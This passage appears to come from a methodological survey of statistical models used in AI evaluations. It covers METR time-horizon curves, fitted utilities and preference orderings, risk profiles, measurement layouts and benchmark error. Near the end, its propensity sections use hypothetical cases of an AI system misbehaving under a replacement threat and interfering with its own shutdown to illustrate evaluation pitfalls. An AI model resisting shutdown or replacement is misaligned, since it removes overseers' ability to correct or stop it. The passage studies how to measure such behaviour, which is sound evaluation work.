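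Barry reached this version through the faulty penalty. He had no good reason to pull slopes towards zero, but pulling them towards their average seemed sensible, so he tried that instead. Predictions for held-out families kept improving as he strengthened the pull, and in the limit all the slopes are equal. In terms of partial pooling, the best between-system variance for the slopes was zero.

Zhao (2026), *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, another reanalysis of METR's runs, fits each system's slope separately. The slopes of the ten strongest systems range from 0.42 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.70 for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of these differences may be real, but Barry's result means that estimating each slope from one system's runs adds more error to predictions than ignoring the real differences does.

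With the shared slope, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 8.4, and its 80% horizon rises from about 70 minutes to about 96. These changes are large because its own slope is the flattest of the ten. If this system really is unusually unreliable on easy tasks and unusually good at hard ones, the shared slope gives the wrong horizons, and an average score over 20 systems cannot rule that out.

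Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with a stricter test, in which they removed each group of families for all systems at once. In Barry's version, other systems' runs on a held-out family still help to estimate the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian used four scores under three ways of weighting the tasks, and the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was the score that tests the 50% horizon directly, with all tasks weighted equally. The case for sharing is therefore a little weaker for the 50% horizon, the number most readers take from METR's plot, than the overall count suggests.

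### One flexible curve for all AI systems

Both versions of METR's curve assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that a more flexible curve would be better, but that METR had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. This is true if every AI system needs its own extra parameters. Nguyen and Fithian avoid the problem by fitting one flexible curve for all the systems:

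log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × f(log₂ t)

Each system has its own level a, but all 26 systems share the slope b and the function f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI systems. The function is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces, and it can only rise as tasks get longer. With four interior joints and both ends fixed, it adds only about four free parameters.

This curve had better average scores than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures. METR's own splines, fitted separately to each AI system, had not beaten the shared-slope curve.

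| Behavioural model | Parameters for 26 AI systems | Predictions on held-out families |
|---|---|---|
| Separate slope for each system | 52 | worse than a shared slope on 11 of 12 scores |
| Shared slope | 27 | the standard of comparison |
| Shared slope and shared spline | about 31 | better on all 12 scores |
| Separate spline for each system | roughly 400 | worse in Barry's test |

How the parameters are shared matters most here. Adding 25 separate slopes to the shared-slope curve makes its predictions worse, while adding four parameters that all the systems share makes them better. A separate slope depends on one system's runs, and much of it may reflect that system's luck on a few tasks. Luck is a much less likely explanation when 26 systems fail the same 20-minute task more often than the straight line predicts.

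The comparison between shared and separate splines does not isolate the effect of sharing, however, because the splines also differed in other ways. Barry's had 15 joints and were fitted by minimising squared error, whereas Nguyen and Fithian's had four and were fitted using the likelihood. Nguyen and Fithian say only that the lack of sharing "likely" caused the earlier failure. Barry also fitted local regression, another flexible method, to each system separately, and it predicted about as well as METR's original curve, so separate flexible curves do not always predict poorly.

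Sharing is also limited by the number of tasks, which adding AI systems doesn't increase. The function f describes how difficulty varies with human time across tasks, and there are only 228 tasks in 79 families. If the 10-minute tasks happen to be unusually hard, they will be hard for every system, and a spline fitted to a hundred systems would have the same kink.

Nguyen and Fithian's spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On METR's suite, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are not much harder for AI systems than 3-minute tasks, but five-hour tasks are much harder than 30-minute ones. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a smaller improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's logarithmic plot shows them as equal.

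Most of the improvement in prediction comes from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, in the flat region. Their 50% horizons change substantially, and some move outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the curves nearly coincide. The evidence for improvement is much stronger for the systems as a group than for any one of them, since most of the confidence intervals for single systems include zero improvement.

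Nguyen and Fithian's second model gives each of the 228 tasks its own difficulty, assumed to equal f plus a random deviation for the task's family and another for the task itself. This is a form of partial pooling, so the difficulties are not free parameters. The model also beat the shared-slope curve on all 12 scores.

Its estimates of the AI systems' abilities, which don't directly involve human time, closely match METR's published horizons after rescaling (R² = 0.996). METR's curve therefore seems to capture overall ability on these tasks well. The weak step is converting that ability into minutes of human work.

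### Whether the curve or the tasks matter more

Barry responds to concerns about the curve by arguing that most reasonable alternatives stay inside METR's confidence intervals and that the choice of tasks matters more. METR's data support his point about tasks. When METR moved to the 228-task suite, GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131.

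A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. About 15% of METR's suite is public, and removing those tasks lowers the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. Most other systems change by only 5% to 10%. The difference comes almost entirely from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better on these five than its predecessor, with success on one rising from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry considers the high scores legitimate.

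The human times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of METR's estimates for untimed tasks fall within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest systems.

To estimate the effect of noise in the task lengths, Barry added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this reduced the horizon estimated with METR's curve by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and the one estimated with the shared-slope curve by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. The two curves almost agree after the correction, so noisy task lengths might explain much of the gap between them. But the extrapolation is very uncertain, and Barry can't rule out a true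 reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

Barry is probably right about which uncertainty is larger for the strongest systems, but the choice of curve still matters. A wide interval suggests that the estimate might be wrong in either direction, whereas most of the alternative curves lower recent 50% horizons. Evaluators can correct this kind of bias without new runs, while a better sample of long tasks takes months to build. Nguyen and Fithian's results also include exceptions to Barry's claim, since some of their estimates for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fall outside METR's intervals.

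### Four growth trends that fit the same results

Many readers of METR's plot care less about any one horizon than about how fast horizons grow. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a Bayesian item-response model in which the ability of AI systems follows a trend over time. He tried four trends:

- a straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon
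- a quadratic, which means that growth speeds up
- a power law, which can speed up or slow down
- an S-shaped curve, which levels off.

All four fit METR's results about equally well. Their leave-one-out scores differ by at most about 6 units, and their Brier scores are nearly identical. The table gives the mean dates on which AI systems would reach a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets. Moss associates the 125-year threshold with the AI Futures project's forecast of an automated programmer.

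| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

The S-shaped trend almost never reaches either threshold. The mean dates from the straight-line and quadratic trends differ by ten months for the first threshold and by two years and seven months for the second. Each interval is calculated as if its trend were correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which trend to use.

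METR's thousands of runs help little in choosing a trend, because they are used to estimate each AI system's ability, and the trend is then fitted to one point per system. *Time Horizon 1.1* gave new estimates for only 14 systems. Running each system another eight times would make the points more precise but would not add more of them. Leave-one-out scores also help little, because they mostly test how well a model predicts missing entries in the existing table, where the four trends are nearly the same. Holding out the newest AI systems would be closer to testing a forecast, but it would leave even fewer systems for fitting the trend.

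Moss also tried a trend that reaches infinity on a finite date. The posterior for that date was practically the same as the prior, so the runs gave him almost no information about it. Kwa reports a similar problem in AI Futures' forecasting model. One parameter controls how much faster than exponential the growth is. Changing it can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there are few data to estimate it.

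In the discussion below Moss's post, one of METR's researchers objected that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the trends would fit those early systems badly. Moss then refitted all four trends to the combined data. Their scores differed by at most about 3 units, even less than before, although none of the smooth trends fit a visible bend in the data well. It will eventually be possible to determine the shape of the trend from more data of the same kind, unlike the split between two abilities that every task needs equally, but those data arrive slowly, with each new AI system.

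The same post argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so an AI system that succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty will do worse on a randomly chosen task of that length. For example, if difficulty has a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, the average success rate is about 70%. At 50% the two rates are equal, because hard and easy tasks balance out.

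METR's researchers replied that their curve already averages over tasks of each length, since it is fitted to all of them together, and Moss accepted that he had misdescribed it. The estimates still differ widely. A METR researcher reported that, for the strongest system in Moss's analysis, METR's curve gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, while Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for an average task and 5 minutes for a random task. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. He suspected that Moss's model overestimated the variation in difficulty because it treated METR's rough guesses of task length as measured times.

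### Failure rates within a task

Some analysts have used METR's curve to infer what happens during a task. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord observed that the results roughly fit a constant failure rate for each minute of human work. That model needs only one parameter per AI system, while METR's curve has two, as *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) points out in applying it to mathematical problems. Later analyses with a second parameter fitted a failure rate that falls as the task goes on, and in 2026 Ord concluded that AI agents become less likely to fail per minute the further they get.

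Zhao proves that the curve cannot support this conclusion. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate r, so that the chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−rt), but r varies from task to task. If r follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the average success rate on tasks of length t is

1 / (1 + t/h)

which is exactly METR's curve with a slope of 0.69. With h at one hour, success is 50% at one hour and 33% at two. If all tasks had the same constant rate, success at two hours would be 25%. The failure rate appears to fall in the second hour although it doesn't fall within any task. The hardest tasks have already produced most of their failures in the first hour, so the successes that remain come mainly from easier tasks.

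Zhao's general result allows the failure rate within a task to change over time. Each task has its own difficulty Z, and the chance of success is

e^(−Z × (t/s)^k)

where s is a fixed time scale. The failure rate falls during a task if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. METR's curve can be written as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β is the slope b divided by 0.69. Zhao shows that a suitable distribution of Z can produce this curve for any k that is at least β, and for no smaller k. If β is below 1, falling, constant and rising failure rates are therefore all possible. This is the case whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth.

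With one run per task, k is an unidentified parameter, and adding thousands of tasks would not help. Repeated runs of the same task do help. If the runs are independent once the task's difficulty is fixed, the chance that two runs both succeed is the square of the chance for one:

e^(−2Z × (t/s)^k)

The factor of 2 has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times as long. An AI system should therefore succeed in both of two runs on a task of length t as often as it succeeds in a single run on a task of length 2^(1/k) × t. The longer task is twice as long if k is 1, about 1.4 times as long if k is 2, and four times as long if k is 0.5. The evaluator can estimate both success curves and measure the distance between them.

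Repeated runs show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If runs of the same task nearly always have the same outcome, as they do in METR's data, the tasks must differ a lot. Those differences alone can explain a flat overall curve, even if success on any one task would drop steeply as it got longer.

The effect is small, however. Suppose β is 0.8 and the AI system attempts tasks at its 50% horizon. Two runs both succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2. With one pair of runs per task, the difference between 36% and 43% would reach two standard errors only with about 200 tasks of that length. Zhao pools tasks of all lengths and many pairs of runs, which helps, but he has only METR's 170 or 228 tasks.

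Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task, since no AI system's 95% interval for k lay entirely below 1. For the five strongest systems in the older release, the intervals lay entirely above 1, which suggests that failure rates rise during a task. GPT-5's chance of succeeding twice at a task was about the same as its chance of succeeding once at a task 1.2 times as long. Results were less consistent in the newer release, where nine of the ten strongest systems had intervals above 1 when Zhao used all tasks, but none did when he used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

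These results depend on several assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm:

- Runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. Runs launched together may share faults in the infrastructure, which would make them agree more often and push the estimate of k up. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches. In the newer release, he could do this for only five of the ten strongest systems, and three had intervals above 1.
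- The spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.
- METR's decisions about which tasks to rerun did not depend on how hard they were in a way that varied with task length.
- The overall success curve has the shape that METR assumes.
- A task that takes a person an hour behaves like the first hour of a longer task.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend, because METR's suite never includes the same task at two lengths. Without that assumption, a k above 1 could mean that difficulty for AI systems grows faster across tasks than the time humans need. Zhao proposes separating the two explanations by running AI systems repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

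## Models of preferences and propensities

METR's success curve places every task on a scale of how long it takes humans, before any AI system attempts it. Preferences have no such scale, because nobody knows in advance how much an AI system values one outcome compared with another. An evaluator therefore has to estimate at least one parameter for every outcome. Models of propensities, which describe how often an AI system behaves in a certain way, have a related problem, because the behaviour may depend on many features of the situation at once.

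### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 AI systems two outcomes at a time and asked each system which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented every pair in both orders and, in most experiments, asked each question ten times.

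The order in which options are presented can change the preference an evaluator records. When GPT-4o was offered a choice between $3,000 and a car, it always answered "A", whichever option came first. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000, and always took the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as indifference, and averaging over the two orders turns it into a 50% preference. An evaluator who had used only one order would have recorded a firm preference.

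They then fit a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The AI system chooses x over y whenever the draw for x is higher, which happens with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 1, the system chooses x 76% of the time. A large variance for one outcome brings all of its comparisons closer to 50%.

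With two parameters per outcome, 500 outcomes need 1,000 parameters. Two of them are redundant, because the predictions don't depend on the overall level or scale of the utilities. There are 124,750 possible pairs, and asking about each 20 times would take about 2.5 million answers. Mazeika and colleagues therefore start with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often. After each fit, they add pairs of outcomes that have similar fitted means and have appeared in few comparisons. For the same number of questions, this predicts choices more accurately than picking pairs at random.

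Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer AI systems and four smaller sets of outcomes. Each set had 136 to 168 outcomes, which required fitting 272 to 336 parameters. Each fit used 3,542 to 13,572 answers (median about 9,100), or at least ten per parameter.

That ratio is less reassuring than it looks, because the answers are not independent observations. Zhou and Ackerman set the systems to answer deterministically, so repeating a question would have added no information. If each pair appeared once in each order, the 9,100 answers cover about 4,550 pairs.

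### What accuracy on held-out pairs establishes

Zhou and Ackerman set aside 5% of the pairs before fitting, then checked how often the fitted model predicted which option the AI system chose in each of those pairs. The average accuracy over 28 fits was 94.4%, and the lowest was 88.9%. A model that had only memorised noise could not predict held-out choices this well, so the result is good evidence that the choices follow a common ranking. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier found that accuracy on held-out pairs rises with the size of the AI system.

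High accuracy on random pairs is weaker evidence about the details of a ranking than about its overall order. Suppose a model ranks 150 outcomes and always predicts which of two is preferred when they are ten or more places apart, but is right only half the time when they are closer. Its accuracy on random pairs would still be 94%, because nearly nine pairs in ten are at least ten places apart.

Some of the comparisons were also easy to predict. Three of the four sets combine a group with a number, such as 1,000 people of one religion or 60 giant pandas, and the fitted utilities almost always rise with the number saved. Accuracy averaged 98.6% for religions, where the numbers went up to 1,000, and 92.1% for political policies, which have no such numbers. The high accuracy for religions may therefore come more from the effect of the numbers than from preferences between religions.

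Accuracy also ignores the distances between utilities, which some conclusions depend on. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To calculate such exchange rates, they fit a curve to the utilities of different quantities N of each good:

U(N) = a × log N + b

If the curves for two goods both have a slope a of 0.25, a tenfold exchange rate corresponds to a gap of 0.58 between them. An error of 0.1 in that gap changes the rate by a factor of about 1.5. Two fitted models could make the same prediction for nearly every held-out pair and still give noticeably different exchange rates.

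Held-out pairs have the same outcomes and question format as the pairs used for fitting, so they can't test predictions for a new outcome, which has no parameters yet. Mazeika and colleagues did test other formats. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted utilities stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, reworded them or placed them in the middle of a software task. In free-form questions, the largest AI systems named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

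In a more demanding test, Zhou and Ackerman measured whether an AI system works harder for an outcome it prefers. They asked it for essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. Other AI systems compared the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work done for a high-utility outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that were not ties (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

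The judges could detect real differences in quality, since a system's work won 76.8% of the time when the prompt told it to make a strong effort. Obviously harmful outcomes lowered the win rate to 40.5%, so the stakes had some effect. But even large differences in fitted utility had no reliable effect. A utility model can therefore predict choices between outcomes very well without predicting how hard an AI system will work for them. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced systems, and preferences might still affect other behaviour, such as which task an agent chooses.

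### Several orderings in one AI system

If an AI system usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, no single ranking can explain this cycle, but a mix of rankings can. Suppose the system follows the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) built a behavioural model on this idea in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight AI systems every pair from four lists of 50 items. For each pair, the system had to pick the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the city with more inhabitants or the isotope with the longer half-life.

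Their starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item one score θ and no variance of its own. The richer model has up to five sets of scores. For each choice, the AI system is assumed to draw ordering k with probability πₖ, and then to choose item i over item j with probability

αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ))

The parameter αₖ is the share of choices that amount to a coin toss. It allows for systems that say they have no preference and pick at random.

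A model with a single ordering of 50 items has 49 free scores. A model with five orderings has 254 parameters, made up of 245 free scores, five coin-toss parameters and four free weights. Each list has 1,225 pairs, which gives about five pairs per parameter with five orderings and 25 with one. Chawla and colleagues asked about each pair in four wordings and both orders, and repeated each version, but each list still has only 1,225 choice rates to fit.

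Priors constrain the extra parameters. The prior on the weights favours a few orderings with large weights over many with small ones, and the prior on the scores prevents the infinite score that maximum likelihood would give an item that won every comparison.

To test for overfitting, Chawla and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation and measured the squared error of the predicted choice rates. They held out all the answers about a pair together, so that repeats of a question never appeared in both the training and test data. They compared the five-ordering model with a single ordering, with and without the coin-toss parameter.

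The five-ordering model predicted as well as or better than both alternatives in most cases, but the improvement depended on the task.

| Task | Effective number of orderings | Systems with more than one | Improvement on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway car | 1.0 to 4.9 | 6 of 7 | among the largest |
| Half-lives | 1.0 to 4.5 | 4 of 7 | among the largest |
| Jokes | 1.0 to 3.5 | 5 of 7 | small or none |
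| City populations | 1.0 to 4.9 | 4 of 7 | small or none |

The effective number of orderings is lower than the actual number if some have little weight. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small improvements for jokes and cities to the systems having close to one ordering on those tasks, but by their own estimates most systems had several. Fitting three or four orderings to a system's answers on a task therefore doesn't show that the extra orderings help to predict anything, and an evaluator should check the held-out score for that system and task.

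The largest estimates are the least reliable. In Chawla and colleagues' parameter-recovery tests, the method worked well with up to three orderings, unless most choices were random. With five, the ranking of the scores was mostly right but the scores were less accurate, especially for orderings with little weight. Recovery was worst when there were many similar orderings. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the car dilemmas is 4.89, close to the maximum of five, where the method is weakest, yet its 95% interval runs only from 4.86 to 4.91. Such an interval is calculated on the assumption that the statistical model is correct. Four of the 29 fits, one of which used human answers, also failed the convergence checks.

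### Whether the extra orderings are real

Better predictions show that a single Bradley–Terry ranking leaves out something systematic, but not that the AI system has several rankings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish several rankings from noise correlated across items. Nobody has confirmed the rankings independently, for instance from the systems' written reasoning.

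They also ran a test that does not depend on the five-ordering model. If a system has one ranking and the noise has the same distribution for every item, its choice rates must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B, and at least as often as it chooses B over C. All seven systems violated this condition more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same.

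The rule does not apply to the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues, although Chawla and colleagues include that work among their targets, because the model gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, while B has a mean of 0.9 and C a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. The system then chooses A over B 51% of the time, B over C 98% of the time, and A over C only 63% of the time. These choices break the rule even though the system has a single ranking.

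Unequal variances can't produce a full cycle, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. But Chawla and colleagues report cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles become rare in large systems, at less than 1% of triples. For those systems, one ranking with unequal variances might predict about as well as several rankings, and with 50 items it would have 98 free parameters instead of 254. The five-fold test did not include that model.

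The city task shows why the comparison would be useful. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ordering of the 50 cities by population put Denver 41st, while two other orderings put it third. (Denver is 19th in the United States.) The statistical model represents this with alternative rankings of all 50 cities, but if most of the confusion concerns a few cities, a large variance for each of them might be enough.

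More detailed data would also help. The five-ordering model draws a new ordering for every answer and uses only the total number of wins for each pair. To test whether an AI system switches between rankings, an evaluator could ask for several choices in one conversation and check whether they tend to come from the same ranking. The evaluator could also split the answers by prompt wording, in case one ranking appears mainly when the prompt asks the system to play a role.

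### Few parameters that the data leave open

A model with few parameters can be harder to estimate than one with many. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) studied how six AI systems choose between lotteries. For example, one option might be a 60% chance of $500 and a 40% chance of $200, and the other a safer or riskier lottery. The researchers generated two sets of 10,000 questions and tried to explain the answers with utility functions from economics. Most of these functions have two to four parameters, including one for how sensitive choices are to differences in utility.

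In each set, 6 of the 42 combinations of AI system and utility function in the main comparison did not converge. Some that did converge predicted held-out choices less accurately than chance, with accuracies as low as 20%. The best function for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B was right 94% of the time, compared with 60% for the best function for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues sensibly warn against interpreting a utility function before checking that it predicts the system's choices. Several results for Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version are identical to the last digit, possibly because of a copying error, so comparing those two systems is unreliable.

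Some of the parameters could not be estimated from these questions. Prospect theory, for example, has one parameter for aversion to losses and another for how that aversion grows with the size of the loss. None of the lotteries included a loss, so neither parameter affected any predicted choice. Without them, prospect theory reduces to a power function of the winnings. As expected, prospect theory and the power function had almost the same accuracy in the set where the lotteries differed in expected value, and both failed to converge for the same two AI systems.

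The intervals for the original Llama-3.1-8B show a similar problem. Its best-fitting function was Epstein–Zin utility, which economists designed for choices over time. Comparing the estimates with the priors that Wang and colleagues chose shows how little the answers contributed:

| Parameter | Prior mean and standard deviation | Posterior mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.91, 0.59 |
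| Willingness to shift consumption over time | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.06, 0.51 |
| Discount factor | 0.50, 0.22 | 0.48, 0.19 |
| Sensitivity of choices | 1.60, 1.21 | 1.52, 1.04 |

The 94% interval for risk aversion ran from 0.001 to 1.944, which covers almost everything from risk neutrality to strong risk aversion. The posterior was nearly the same as the prior for all four parameters, so describing this system as moderately risk-averse would mostly repeat the assumption built into the prior.

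A narrow interval can also be misleading. For the instruction-tuned Llama, the discount factor had an interval from 0.997 to 1.000, which probably reflects the prior rather than extreme patience, since the lotteries involve no waiting. For values like those fitted to this system, the discount factor only rescales the utilities. The sensitivity parameter also rescales them, so the answers determine only a combination of the two. The prior strongly disfavours high sensitivity, and setting the discount factor to 1 lets the fit keep sensitivity as low as possible.

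The five-ordering model often predicts well with 254 parameters, but the data sometimes fail to determine the parameters of these models, which have at most four. To estimate each parameter, the questions must vary in a way that makes it affect the answers. Wang and colleagues would need lotteries with losses to measure loss aversion and payments at different dates to measure patience.

### Inferring abilities from task demands

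A measurement layout is a behavioural model that explains success by comparing an AI system's abilities with the demands of each task. John Burden, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They used it to profile 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents solve problems adapted from research on animal cognition.

The evaluator first rates what each task demands, such as how much planning and how much coding it needs. The layout then states how demands and abilities combine. In one simple version, the system must cope with both demands, and the probability of success is

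S(u − d) × S(v − e)

where u and v are the system's planning and coding abilities, d and e are the task's demands, and S is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^−x). A strong planner who cannot code will fail under this rule. In a model that adds the two abilities together, great skill at planning could make up for the lack of coding.

Because the demands are rated in advance, the evaluator can estimate a system's abilities without results from other systems. But as with the additive model, the tasks have to vary in the right way. If every task has demands of 2 for both skills, a success rate of 25% fits both a system with abilities of 2 in each skill and an almost perfect planner with a coding ability of 0.9. A few tasks that need planning but no coding would distinguish the two systems.

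The model's main weakness is its ratings of what each task demands. If a task needs a skill that nobody rated, the model will attribute failures to one of the abilities it does include. The model also assumes a rule for how abilities combine, and a wrong rule can give a precise but misleading profile. An evaluator can test the ratings and the rule by holding out tasks with unusual combinations of demands, such as high planning and low coding.

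### Measuring what changes a propensity

Propensity studies have the same structure, but the outcome is whether the AI system did something it should not have, and the explanatory variables describe the situation. In April 2026, AISI published a study of 12 such factors. It collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 AI systems in 11 test environments and used regression to estimate how much each factor mattered.

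The standard regression for yes-or-no behaviour has the form

log(p/(1 − p)) = c + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂x₁₂

where p is the probability of the behaviour, each x is 1 if a factor is present and 0 if it is absent, and each b is the effect of that factor. If the behaviour occurs in 5% of runs without a factor and its effect is 1, adding the factor raises the rate to about 12.5%. This is more informative than an overall rate, which depends heavily on the situations the evaluator happened to build.

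The number of parameters grows quickly if the effects can vary between systems and environments. Twelve effects for each of 23 systems make 276 parameters, and separate effects in each of 11 environments make 3,036. Factors may also interact. For example, an instruction not to do something might matter only if the system has a reason to do it. Twelve factors form 66 pairs, so including every pairwise interaction would add 66 parameters per system, even if the interactions were the same in every environment.

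The 600,000 samples include about 2,400 for each combination of system and environment, which is plenty for estimating an average rate. But a claim about situations in general rests on only 11 environments. If a factor's true effect varied between environments with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of its average effect would be at least 0.3, however many samples the evaluator collected from these 11. Pooling effects across environments, as HiBayES does with success rates, can make the estimate for each environment more stable, but it is no substitute for testing in new environments.

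### Circular analysis

Propensity research is especially prone to circular analysis because unwanted behaviour is often rare. An evaluator adjusts a scenario until the behaviour appears, then uses results from that scenario to explain why it appears. Those results are not a fair sample, because the scenario was selected for producing them.

Suppose the evaluator writes 20 versions of a scenario and runs each 20 times. The AI system misbehaves 5% of the time in every version, so any differences in the observed rates are due to chance. On average, the version with the most misbehaviour will show a rate of about 16%. The evaluator picks that version, removes a sentence that threatens the system with replacement, and runs it again. The rate falls to about 5%, so the threat appears to have caused the misbehaviour.

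The rate would have fallen just as much if the evaluator had changed nothing. This is regression to the mean. A result chosen for being extreme is usually followed by a more ordinary one, because the luck that made it extreme doesn't repeat. Even if the versions really differ and the selected one has a higher true rate than the others, its first result will tend to overstate that rate. More runs reduce this overstatement but don't eliminate it. With 200 runs per version, the highest observed rate in this example would be about 8%.

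The simplest precaution is to set aside the results that led to the choice and run the selected scenario again, alongside the altered one. In the example, both would then show about 5%, and the threat would appear to have no effect. A safer approach is to fix the scenarios, factors and analysis before collecting the data, and to report every version tested. The earlier runs still show that the behaviour can happen.

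Fresh runs don't remove the bias introduced by tuning the scenario. If the evaluator spent weeks strengthening a threat until the system reacted to it, but left the other factors in their first version, new runs will correctly show that this threat matters more than those factors in this scenario, but not that threats matter more in general. To make the general comparison, the evaluator would have to vary all the factors in environments that nobody had tuned to produce a particular answer.

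### Two explanations for one low rate

Even an accurate estimate of a propensity can fail to show its cause. Suppose an AI system interferes with its own shutdown in 4% of runs. It may notice a way to interfere in 80% of runs and use it in 5% of those, or notice one in only 5% of runs and use it in 80% of those. Both explanations give 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the two rates can't be worked out from the overall rate, and more runs of the same test can't show which explanation is right.

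The difference matters for safety because the system rarely acts on an opportunity it notices in the first case but usually does in the second, where a more capable successor that noticed more opportunities could interfere far more often. To test which explanation is right, the evaluator can tell the system plainly that a shutdown is coming and which file controls it. The interference rate should rise to about 80% if the system had been failing to notice the opportunity, and stay near 5% otherwise. Ten runs would usually be enough to tell these rates apart.

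The added information could also change the system's behaviour, for instance by making the scenario look like a test or seem to invite interference. The evaluator can check for this by giving the information in several ways, including letting the system find it during ordinary work. The evaluator can also record whether the system opened the file in each run. This splits the single outcome into two, so the evaluator can estimate both rates directly.

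## Average scores on large benchmarks

The models of preferences and propensities had either hundreds of parameters or a few that the questions couldn't determine. An average score is a much simpler model of behaviour, with one success rate for the whole benchmark. Estimating that rate from thousands of questions almost eliminates overfitting. With 2,000 questions, the shared rate from the ten-task example would have a mean squared error of 0.2099 on the observed runs and 0.2101 on a repeat.

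### The standard error of an average score

If an AI system attempts n independent questions once each and its true success rate is p, the standard error of its average score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At a true rate of 0.7, the standard error is about 10 percentage points for 20 questions and about 1 point for 2,000. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so a hundred times as many questions make it ten times smaller. The table shows the size of this error for some well-known tests, assuming the same true rate and independent questions.

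| Test | Questions | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 15 | 11.8 | ± 23 |
| LangChain's tool-use test | 20 | 10.2 | ± 20 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 75 | 5.3 | ± 10 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 3.6 | ± 7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 500 | 2.0 | ± 4 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 5,000 | 0.6 | ± 1.3 |

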